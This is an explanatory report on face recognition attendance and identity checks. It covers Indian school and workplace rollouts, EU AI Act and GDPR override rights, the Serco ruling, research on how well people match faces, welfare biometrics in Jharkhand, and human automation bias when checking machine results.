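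The rules for resolving disagreements between the two records should depend on the error. If the app marks a teacher absent but the head certifies the same day that the teacher was there, the pay office can reasonably accept the head's word, because delay hurts the teacher and the head can be held accountable for the signature. If the app marks a teacher present who has not signed the register, neither record should be accepted automatically. Someone has to ask the teacher, who may have forgotten to sign.

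### Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Hyderabad

People Matters' *Tamil Nadu's HR department to adopt mandatory face-ID attendance from June 1* reports that a circular requires staff in one department, Human Resource Management, to use a biometric system, complete a face check and continue the manual record, all on the same day. The stated aim is punctuality, after complaints that some employees came late.

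Keeping both kinds of record gives the department an outside check, but the article mentions no rule for disagreements, which would be common. Suppose 100 employees are present, the face check misses 2% of them, and 1% forget to fill in the manual record. If these errors are independent, the two records will disagree about three people a day, or about 60 times in a month of 20 working days. A majority vote among the three records wouldn't settle these cases fairly, because the biometric system and the face check may share a network. If it fails, both would be wrong and would outvote a correct manual entry.

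In Telangana, attendance errors can affect whether a student may sit an exam. The Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Recognition Tied To Exam Eligibility* (2026) reports that the state government has allowed officials to use face recognition attendance when deciding on exam fee payment and eligibility. The rule applies to student teachers in government and private training colleges from the 2026-27 academic year, and the government told its director of examinations to proceed immediately. The short report mentions no way for a student to contest a missing attendance mark or for a lecturer to correct one.

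Small errors could matter a lot at the state's universities, where students need 75% attendance to sit exams and have their tuition fees reimbursed. *No more food and bed courses* (Akula, 2025) reported this requirement when the universities were about to introduce face recognition. If a student attends a share *a* of her classes and the system misses a share *m* of those, her recorded attendance is *a* × (1 − *m*), so she has to attend 0.75/(1 − *m*) of her classes to reach a recorded 75%.

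| Share of attended days that the system misses | Attendance needed for a recorded 75% | Days needed out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 143 |
| 2% | 76.5% | 146 |
| 10% | 83.3% | 159 |
| More than 25% | Impossible | Impossible |

A student who is careful about attendance can make up for a 2% error, but the system may miss one with an outdated enrolment photograph too often for her to do so. The Hyderabad headmaster's system missed half of the pupils present on the day he described. A student missed at that rate all year would fail to qualify even if she attended every class. She also needs the correction early, because if she first sees the total when she registers for the exam, her lecturers will have forgotten which days she attended. Colleges should show students their record every day and let a lecturer correct it within a week or so.

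When Hyderabad's schools first adopted face recognition for attendance, the officials who introduced it planned to do away with the written register, according to The Hans India. When one teacher photographed a class 6 pupil, the app displayed a different pupil's picture during the upload. The teacher could see the mistake but reportedly had no training on the app, and the article describes no way to correct it. Teachers also had to send the day's attendance to higher officials, so an uncorrected error would have gone into the official record.

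| Case | What staff could change | Who decided | The person meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh, June 2026 | No correction by the school reported | Cluster principals, who had to match pay bills to the app | Two days unrecorded, with pay at risk |
| Madhya Pradesh, from September 2026 | Cluster principals could accept an explanation | Cluster principals | Paid under the state's rule, but threatened with loss of pay in some districts |
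| Tamil Nadu, June 2026 | Staff kept a manual record as well | No rule reported for disagreements | Depends on which record the department believes |
| Telangana, July 2026 | No correction reported | Examinations director, with the state's teacher training council | May lose the right to sit an exam |
| Hyderabad, earlier | No correction reported | Not reported | May stay wrongly marked in the official record |

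### What teachers do with the roll call

Building in an override means assuming that there is a correct answer and the machine got it wrong. Teachers don't always see attendance that way. *Less Work for Teacher?*, a chapter by the education researcher Neil Selwyn, examines a face recognition roll call sold to Australian schools, which he gives the pseudonym AutoRoll. He and his colleagues read its patents, marketing and developers' blogs, and interviewed people from across the education sector.

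Cameras on the classroom wall identify the pupils and fill in the roll. According to one of the founders, the teacher then logs in, confirms that the entries are correct and submits them. The teacher therefore makes the final decision, and the override is part of the normal workflow, so nobody has to wait for a complaint. In theory, this is about as good as a built-in override can be.

The teachers and union officials interviewed still objected. They use the roll call to greet pupils, settle the class and notice from a pupil's answer that something is wrong. The roll call also helps new teachers learn names, and classmates may explain why someone is missing. One interviewee described waiting ten minutes before taking the roll so that a pupil who was having troubles and was often late would avoid another late mark. Teachers cannot do this if a camera takes the roll in the first minute.

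Selwyn concludes that AutoRoll's designers treated the roll as a record of fact, whereas for some teachers it calls for judgement. An override button would only partly solve this. The teacher could change "late" to "on time", but only openly, against a timestamp, and she might have to explain herself to someone who has never met the pupil. Some people will prefer that, since unseen leniency may go to the pupils a teacher likes. Waiting is also a safety risk, because for those ten minutes the school doesn't know who is missing.

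A system could record when a pupil arrived and leave the teacher to decide whether that counts as late. Staff could change the recorded time only if it was wrong. The school would then know at once who was in the room, and the teacher would keep her discretion. This wouldn't bring back the greeting at roll call or help a new teacher learn names, so an occasional spoken roll call would still be useful. A teacher who knows the class is also more likely to notice when the camera mistakes one pupil for another.

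The study is good evidence of what some teachers value, but it did not measure how accurate the roll was or how the system affected pupils. Only a handful of schools had adopted AutoRoll, and several of the critical interviewees represented teachers' unions. Their prediction that staff would end up rebooting and resetting the device is plausible, but they opposed its use.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

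The EU's AI Act allows both kinds of override. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, those whose uses lawmakers consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer, such as a school or employer, to carry out.

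For both types, the provider has to identify the measures before it sells the system. A vendor could meet part of its duty with a manual that tells schools to keep a signed register and explains when to use it, but it could hardly rely on a register that a school started on its own after the app failed.

Under paragraph 4, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely. A head teacher who can see a wrong entry but can't get it changed anywhere does not seem to have the power to override or reverse it.

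It is harder to tell whether the power works in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that staff have had training. This is cheap, but a site can pass without anyone ever catching an error. Or researchers can watch staff at work and measure whether they notice wrong results and reverse them correctly. That gives real evidence, but it takes experts and money, and the results may not apply to other sites.

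### Whether attendance systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses but does not name attendance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive, so an attendance system is high-risk under the Annex only if it falls under one of the existing entries, three of which are worth checking.

The biometrics entry covers remote identification, in which a system recognises people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A classroom camera that identifies pupils as they sit down probably qualifies. The Act exempts verification whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a gate that compares a traveller with her passport is not covered. The Malaysian classroom system is harder to classify because students stand in front of a screen and wait for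 a countdown, which looks like active involvement.

The education entry covers admission, the assessment of learning, the level of education a person should receive, and cheating in tests. An ordinary school register fits none of these well. A system like Telangana's, which helps decide who may sit an exam, is closer, but the part on admission concerns access to institutions, so a lawyer could argue either way.

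The employment entry covers systems used to manage working relationships, including decisions on the terms of work and the monitoring of performance and behaviour. A face recognition clock that determines pay or triggers discipline may well fall under it. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test in the draft is whether the system materially influences decisions about workers, even if a manager formally makes them. An old punch clock or a simple card reader would normally fall outside the entry because it isn't an AI system.

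A provider can claim an exemption from the high-risk rules if the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human decision, but not if it profiles people. Software that only logs arrival times might qualify, but software that ranks employees by punctuality probably would not. The Commission says human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the rules just by adding a person who confirms each result.

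These guidelines are still a draft. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented them on 19 May 2026, there is no timetable for adopting them, and they will not be binding even after adoption. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The classification matters a great deal for face recognition roll calls, because remote biometric identification brings an extra duty. Under paragraph 5 of Article 14, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have each verified it. The exceptions cover law enforcement and border control, among others, but not schools. If the rule applied to every presence mark at the site with 950 arrivals, and each check took ten seconds, two people would need more than five hours of work between them each morning, which would cancel out the time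 saved. The rule also does little for someone marked absent by mistake, since this usually happens because the system did not identify them.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, gives sites more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometrics, employment and education. Systems already on the market by then benefit from a grace period, so a school that buys early may use a system for years without these protections unless it writes them into the contract.

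### Contesting a decision and refusing a face scan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU some of this protection. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lost day's pay or exclusion from an exam would probably count, while a short wait at a gate would not. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for face templates because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people.

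A human signature at the end is not always enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to attendance. If an EU employer copied Madhya Pradesh's order of June 2026 and punished managers for passing any pay bill that did not match the app, a manager's approval would mean little. Article 22 doesn't prescribe where the human decision is recorded, so it can be inside the system or on paper, as long as the person who makes it can change the outcome.

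The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations now have more freedom to automate decisions that use ordinary data, but they must still let people contest a significant decision and obtain human intervention. Whether these rules apply depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Decisions based on specially protected data remain under tighter limits, so a British employer has more freedom with a card reader or a phone's location than with a face scan.

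A right to contest mistakes doesn't help someone who objects to the scan itself. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), dealt with this problem in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to monitor attendance. According to the ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024), these organisations had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres.

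Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Bans Serco Leisure's Use of Facial Recognition for Employee Attendance* reports that Serco had not shown that the scans were necessary or proportionate when it could have used ID cards or fobs. Serco had also presented scanning as a requirement for getting paid, and the ICO (2024) found that it did not offer staff a clear alternative. Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use* adds that the company had established neither a lawful basis for the processing nor the separate condition that biometric data requires. Mentioning an alternative in a staff handbook would therefore not have been enough to make the scans lawful.

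The Madhya Pradesh High Court raised a similar point under Indian law in a case about attendance by photograph. It saw no breach of male teachers' privacy but thought female staff needed some other solution, according to Verdictum's *Male Staffer's Privacy Not Violated By Photograph Based Attendance Proof*. In Hyderabad, a few parents objected to teachers photographing adolescent girls for the school's app.

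An alternative for people who refuse the scan also helps people the camera can't recognise. If a site has a card reader for objectors, an employee with an outdated photograph can use it the same morning and have their arrival recorded without waiting for a supervisor. But people can lend cards, just as some teachers in Madhya Pradesh faked their location on the website. The site should check card use too, for example by having a guard occasionally compare the cardholder with the photograph on the card.

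## Checking one person by hand

Staff have to identify a refused person before they correct the record, whether the site records corrections in the system or on paper. They first stop the machine from refusing the person again, then establish the person's identity another way, decide the case, correct the record, tell the person what happened, and repair the enrolment if the fault would otherwise recur. Establishing identity is the hardest step, and how well it goes depends mostly on whether the staff member already knows the person by sight.

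### Stopping further refusals

Someone who has used up their retries should leave the queue and go to a desk. Staff there ask for the person's name, which a one-to-many system does not require at check-in, and note the time and door so that someone can find the failed attempt later.

A refusal can still cause harm after the person has left the camera. Suppose a school's software texts parents at 9:15 about every pupil without a mark, and at 9:10 the office is still checking one pupil. The office needs a way to mark that entry as "being checked" so that the software delays the text. A payroll clock needs a similar hold, or it may deduct the hours while the supervisor is still looking for the rota.

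### Another route to identity

The fallback check must not depend on whatever made the first check fail. If an employee's enrolment photograph is eight years old and the staff card carries the same picture, the guard has to compare the employee's face with the same outdated photograph that the automated system used. The guard could instead check a driving licence, which has a different photograph, or use a card with a PIN, which doesn't require one.

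| Route | What it establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Second photo document | The face resembles a picture from another source | The guard may match it wrongly, and many pupils carry no document |
| Card and PIN | The person holds the card and knows the number | A friend can lend both |
| Questions about the person's record | The person knows details that few others know | Relatives and close colleagues know them too |
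| Colleague or teacher | Somebody recognises the person | The colleague may be away, or willing to lie |
| Rota or timetable | The site expects someone of that name | It does not identify the person at the desk |

The routes work better together. For instance, a rota entry plus a colleague's identification is strong evidence and usually takes only a phone call. The guard should ask the colleague "Who is this?" rather than "Is this Priya?", because the colleague can't answer the first question with a polite yes.

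### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

A colleague is useful because people recognise familiar faces far better than they match unfamiliar ones. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues tested this with footage from a cheap security camera at the University of Glasgow. They showed three groups of 20 people clips of ten psychology lecturers entering a building. The groups were students whom all the lecturers had taught, students from other departments, and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. Everyone then saw good photographs of 20 lecturers and rated how sure they were that each had appeared in the clips.

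The lecturers' own students were very accurate. The other students did poorly, and the police officers did no better. In a second experiment, Burton and colleagues hid the head, body or walk of people the viewers knew. Hiding the head reduced accuracy by far the most, so the students had been recognising faces and not just coats or a way of walking.

The first experiment tested memory as well as perception, because nobody saw a clip and a photograph together. But familiarity also helps when people compare two pictures directly. *More than a sum of parts* describes a test in which viewers matched photographs to poor CCTV images. Viewers who knew the people were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't know them did significantly worse on the same images. The gap was smaller in *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, where the faces were tiny reflections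 in the eyes of someone in a photograph. Viewers who knew the faces scored 84% and those who didn't scored 71%, while guessing would score 50%.

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities whom the students didn't know, and asked them to make one pile per person. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of them made two. Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities made a median of two, and nearly all sorted the pack perfectly. The British students rarely put the two women in the same pile. Instead, they mistook one person for several, and a guard who does that at a door turns away somebody who belongs there.

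A teacher taking a roll call has seen each pupil in different lights, moods and haircuts, whereas a guard has one photograph and a few seconds. It therefore makes sense to send a refused pupil to the form teacher and a refused worker to a supervisor, even if the guard is nearer. But familiarity takes time to build. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues found in *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images* that brief familiarisation helped little, so a guard who studies a sheet of photographs before the shift will probably do little better than a stranger. The same is probably true of a supply teacher, or any teacher in the first week of term. A lecturer with 300 students may never learn most of their faces.

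### Matching a stranger to a photograph

The test most similar to a guard's photo check took place at the Sydney passport office. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 34 students walked up to the desks of 30 passport officers. The officer saw a photograph of either the student or somebody else for ten seconds and judged whether it showed the student. Officers rejected 6% of the students' own photographs and accepted 14% of the photographs of other people.

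Real impostors might do better than that, because the researchers picked each false photograph from only 17 students of the same sex, whereas someone borrowing a pass can look for an owner who closely resembles them. Burton and colleagues cite a supermarket trial in which cashiers caught only 36% of shoppers carrying a photo card of someone who resembled them. The cashiers caught 66% even when there was no particular resemblance.

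The valid photographs in Sydney were also only a few days old. Two years later, the researchers asked the same students for new pictures and had 27 officers and 38 untrained students compare them with the earlier photographs or with official ID. This time the viewers recognised only 70.9% of the genuine pairs but correctly rejected 89.4% of the false ones. Older photographs therefore seem to shift errors towards refusing genuine people, as Jenkins and colleagues' sorting task would also suggest.

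Giving staff more time at the desk only partly prevents errors. White (2014), in *Redesigning Photo-ID*, cites an error rate above 15% for matching a live person to a recent, high-quality photograph with no time limit. Experience doesn't seem to help, because officers' years of service did not predict their accuracy in any of the Sydney tests.

### Reviewing the machine's false matches

Researchers chose the false photographs in those studies by eye. Staff who review a face recognition system see pairs of faces that an algorithm has mistaken for the same person, which could be harder to tell apart. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm used* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the study.

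The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they set four thresholds, giving one false match in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million comparisons. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. From each band, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice. They added the three lowest-scoring genuine pairs that the algorithm still accepted at the strictest threshold.

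There were 12 pairs per algorithm, and each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged one algorithm's pairs on a tablet, without a time limit. They did not see the algorithm's decision, which can sway a reviewer. They answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pictures showed different people to certain that they showed the same person, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

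| Pairs shown | Reviewers who said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Genuine pairs | 67% |
| False matches, loosest band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% |
| False matches, middle band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | About 10% |
| False matches, strictest band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% |

The middle figure follows from the paper's measure of sensitivity, *d′*. If *H* is the share of genuine pairs that reviewers accept and *F* is the share of false matches they accept, then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. For the loosest band, *d′* is 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81, and the paper reports 1.24 for the strictest. Every band used the same genuine pairs, so the whole decline comes from a rise in *F*, because the false matches that survive a strict threshold look more alike.

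Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught 79% of false matches at the strictest setting, down from 91.5%. The share missed more than doubled, but the paper's discussion section incorrectly says that detection fell by more than half.

A site shouldn't loosen its threshold to make the reviewers' job easier. In a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 accepts 1,000, and reviewers with these miss rates would let through almost 90 of them. At 1 in 100,000, the algorithm accepts ten. Reviewers would miss a larger share of those, but would let through only two or three.

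The choice of algorithm mattered too. In the strictest band, reviewers passed roughly 17% of the false matches from the two best algorithms and 29% from the worst, although all four had performed comparably by themselves. Edakoth and colleagues reasonably suggest that buyers consider this, but the band included only three pairs from each algorithm, so one striking pair of lookalikes could change the ranking.

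### From the laboratory to the 28 takeovers

If staff at the site with 950 arrivals accepted only 67% of the 28 genuine people sent to them that morning, they would wrongly refuse about nine. That figure is pessimistic for several reasons. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs. They counted every "not sure" as a refusal, whereas a guard who isn't sure can ask for another document. They also showed three false pairs for every genuine one, which may have taught reviewers to expect strangers. Most people a check-in camera refuses do belong there, and a guard who knows this will probably refuse fewer genuine people but let more impostors through.

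The site's task is harder than the study's in some ways. All the photographs in the study were good, and the algorithms had accepted all the genuine pairs. The 28 are people whom the machine failed to capture or recognise, so some of them will have worse enrolment photographs than anyone in the study. The 67% is also based on only six different genuine pairs, because several pairs appeared in more than one of the four surveys.

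The live test in Sydney gives a more hopeful estimate. At its 6% refusal rate, staff would turn away about two of the 28. With photographs as old as those in the second Sydney test, staff would turn away about eight. A site with recent photographs and a second way to confirm identity can reasonably hope to turn away only about two, though nobody has measured this at a real check-in desk.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

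Some systems show staff the most similar faces on file and ask them to pick the match. In 2015, White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using the software that Australian passport staff used to look for fraudulent applications. It searched more than a million passport photographs and displayed the eight most similar. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched. Half of the lists included the applicant.

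| Group | People tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff, with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff averaged eight years in the job but did no better than members of the public. The examiners made fewer errors mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. When the right person was on the list, they missed that person about as often as everyone else did.

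The examiners may have been better because they had more training, spent more of the day comparing faces and worked alongside other specialists, or because people with a talent for the work were more likely to stay in it. It is hard to tell which, especially with only seven examiners. Accuracy across the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so an employer who has to rely on staff to compare faces would probably gain more by testing candidates on that task than by counting their years of service.

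Children were harder still. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students got 45.1% of the lists right for adults in their forties but 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13, even though the children's photographs were fewer years apart.

The software is more than a decade old and the task is harder than most check-ins, so the 48% is weak evidence of how often guards make mistakes today. But the study is still a reason to keep candidate lists away from the front desk. A guard who asks for a name first compares the person with one photograph, instead of eight that the software chose because they look like that person.

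### Deciding when the evidence is thin

The decision is easy when the guard has a name, a second document and a colleague who recognises the person. When the guard has only a face and a photograph, the effect of a second opinion depends on the rule for disagreements. If the site refuses someone only when two people independently say that the faces differ, then at the rates in Edakoth and colleagues' study, the share of genuine people refused drops from 33% to 11%, or from nine of the 28 to three. The share of strict-band false matches that get through rises from 21% to 38%. Requiring two people to agree before admitting anyone lets through 4% of those false matches but refuses 55% of genuine people. In practice, two people looking at the same misleading photograph will often make the same mistake, so both the gains and the losses would be smaller, and a document from another source adds more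 than a second opinion.

Provisional admission is often better than admitting or refusing someone outright. An office can give the employee a day badge, have someone walk them to their team, and record them as admitted with their identity unconfirmed. Someone then has to check the employee's identity by a set time, such as noon, or the provisional entry will become permanent because nobody followed it up. A school can let a pupil into class on the same terms, since the teacher will know within a minute whether it is the right child.

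This works where staff can still correct a wrong admission an hour later. It is unsuitable for a drug store or for an adult collecting a child, because the harm may be done by then. In those cases, the person should wait until staff have confirmed their identity by a second route. Staff should offer them a seat and make a quick phone call.

### Correcting the record and telling the person

Once staff have decided, they correct every entry that the error touched. If the camera mistook Ana for Bea, staff need to mark Ana present and also check whether Bea is there, because nobody has seen her yet. They also have to correct anything the wrong entry set off, such as a text to a parent or a pending payroll deduction.

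Before the person leaves the desk, staff should tell them what the machine recorded, what staff have entered instead, and whether the same thing may happen tomorrow. A worker whose pay depends on the entry should get a copy showing the time and the name of the person who made the correction. If staff refuse the correction, they should say who can review the decision and how soon. Without this information, a worker may not find out until payday that the correction never went through.

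### Repairing the enrolment

Staff need to correct an old photograph or a mistyped card number in the person's file, or the person will be back at the desk every day, but a fault caused by the morning sun needs no change to the file. Staff can quickly tell the two apart by having the person try again later in better light. If the machine fails to recognise a well-enrolled person 2% of the time and its failures are independent, two failures in a row should happen in about one in 2,500 pairs of attempts, so a bad enrolment is the likelier explanation when someone has just failed twice.

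Replacing an employee's enrolled photograph should require stronger proof than admitting the person for the day. A guard's mistake in admitting an impostor lasts only until evening, but if the guard also enrols a new photograph, the system will admit the impostor every morning and refuse the real employee. A colleague's word may be enough for a day badge, but a new enrolment should also require a document and preferably a different member of staff to handle it. The site should then compare the new photograph with everyone else's, in case it resembles someone already enrolled.

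Keeping several photographs of each person may also help staff compare faces, since a single picture shows little of how someone's appearance varies. The evidence is mixed, however, so keeping a recent photograph is the safer choice. *Search efforts and face recognition* reports that in some experiments, seeing several photographs of a stranger helped viewers accept genuine pairs without accepting more false ones. In others, viewers accepted more of both, and some experiments found no effect.

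### When the exception route is weak: ration shops in Jharkhand

All these steps assume that someone at the point of refusal has the authority to override the machine. Where nobody does, or where staff would be worse off for doing so, people the machine wrongly refuses lose benefits. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied what happened when the Indian state of Jharkhand tightened identity checks in shops that distribute subsidised food, requiring customers to prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID.

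The researchers combined a large randomised trial with natural experiments, which compare people affected by a reform with people who were not. In the trial, the biometric requirement did not by itself reduce the diversion of food, and beneficiaries who had not registered an Aadhaar number received about 10% less. Corruption fell later, when the state began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, but genuine beneficiaries lost food at that stage too. Across all the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

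That total includes people whose paperwork was not in order and people who lost out when deliveries shrank, as well as people whose fingerprint scans failed. The trial varied the identity requirement but not the exception route, so we can't tell from it how many of them would have received their food under a better manual procedure. It does show that a stricter check can take food from people who are entitled to it without stopping the fraud it was meant to stop.

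The same researchers had found a better outcome in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric smartcards for paying pensions and wages on public works. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar report on a rollout randomised over 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. Payments became faster and less corrupt, and access to the programme did not decline. The rollout was incomplete, which may have protected some people whom a strict biometric rule would have excluded. In a later review of more than a decade of such research, Muralidharan and colleagues listed built-in safeguards first among five policy suggestions.

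For a ration shop, the safeguard could be a provisional sale. The shopkeeper hands over the month's grain and writes down the name and card number, and an official checks the entry afterwards. If the customer was an impostor, the state loses one ration, whereas a wrong refusal may leave a family short of food for a month. But if the shopkeeper's next delivery depends on his electronic sales, he loses stock every time he serves someone by hand, so the state has to count handwritten sales too.

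## Why staff miss the machine's errors, and what helps

A false match raises no alarm, so only someone checking the machine's results can catch it, and nearly all of those results are right. People are poor at this kind of checking, and psychologists distinguish two ways it fails.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely than its error rate warrants. Suppose a receptionist's job includes comparing each person who comes in with the name and enrolment photograph on her screen. After a month without a system error, she starts sorting the post during the morning rush, and she isn't looking when the system misidentifies a stranger as an employee.

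Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no advice. For example, a guard thinks a visitor's nose doesn't match her photograph, but he lets her in because his screen shows a green "match".

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a receptionist sorts the post instead of monitoring the check-in camera because the camera seems to be working. Bias depends on similar processes, because someone who already has an answer from the machine may give other evidence too little weight.

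The review found complacency and bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias. Bias also affected teams, so a second guard at the same screen is not a dependable check.

### Experiments with simulated cockpits and plants

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, is the classic demonstration of complacency. People without pilot training did three tasks in a computer flight simulation. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and handled most faults. Their third task was to catch the faults it missed. The system handled a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

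People whose system behaved the same way all session caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for people whose system kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the faults. Good eyesight and clear instructions were therefore not enough when people had two other tasks and a system that behaved consistently. Someone who answers the phone while watching a check-in camera that makes a few errors every day works under much the same conditions. The camera also fails far less often than either version of the simulated system, which probably makes its errors harder to catch.

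Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) also used a simulated flight in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and others had only the gauges. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time (an error of omission), compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time (an error of commission).

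Both errors can happen at a school. The office makes an error of omission if it doesn't phone home because the camera marked an absent pupil present and no absence alert came, even though the pupil's teacher has noticed an empty chair. The guard who accepts the green "match" against his own judgement makes an error of commission.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right on several trials in a row, then without warning either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid made participants slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. If the same holds at an entrance, staff will make fewer errors when the screen is blank than when it shows the wrong name.

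### What a label does to a face comparison

A gauge gives a clear reading to anyone who looks at it, but people often misjudge whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, even with nothing to distract them. A machine's advice can therefore influence their answer more when they compare faces than when they read a gauge.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with labels that supposedly came from a recognition system. The label was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the other 20%. People did better when the label was right than when it was wrong or unresolved. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the labels in that study influenced people even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. After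 a round in which every label was right and participants received feedback on their answers, they also made more mistakes when wrong labels appeared. This fits what Wickens and colleagues found about a first failure.

Fysh and Bindemann thought that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this idea with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed data from 343 of them. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, without a time limit, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed the label came from a computer or another human. Half the labels were wrong.

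A label could change a person's sensitivity or their criterion, so the researchers separated the two. Sensitivity, the *d′* from the study of false matches in the last section, measures how well people tell genuine pairs from false ones. The criterion, like the machine's threshold, reflects how much resemblance a person needs before answering "same". It is calculated as −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of genuine pairs the person accepts and *F* is the share of false pairs they accept. Zero is neutral, and higher values mean the person requires more resemblance.

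| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, *z*(0.72) is 0.58 and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a criterion of about 0.05. The two labels moved the criterion in opposite directions, while sensitivity showed no clear change. Howard and colleagues concluded that labels bias the decision rather than distract people from the faces. Their case is good, but sensitivity fell slightly under the "same person" label, and the margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest loss. The volunteers also had only one task and plenty of time, so the results are relevant to the guard, who looked, but much less so to the receptionist, who didn't look.

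The volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications more than a computer's (18% versus 8%), but labels from both sources influenced them equally. A colleague's tentative opinion may therefore sway a guard as much as the result on the screen.

The reviewers in the last section who missed 21% of the hardest false matches had not seen the algorithm's decision. Staff who see it could well miss more, because in Howard and colleagues' study a "same person" label raised acceptance of false pairs from 19% to 25%. The bias also affects people whom the machine wrongly refuses, since a "different people" label lowered acceptance of genuine pairs from 70% to 66%. For the 28 people who need a takeover each morning in the worked example, that drop would mean about one more wrong refusal a day.

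### Better than before, but worse than the machine

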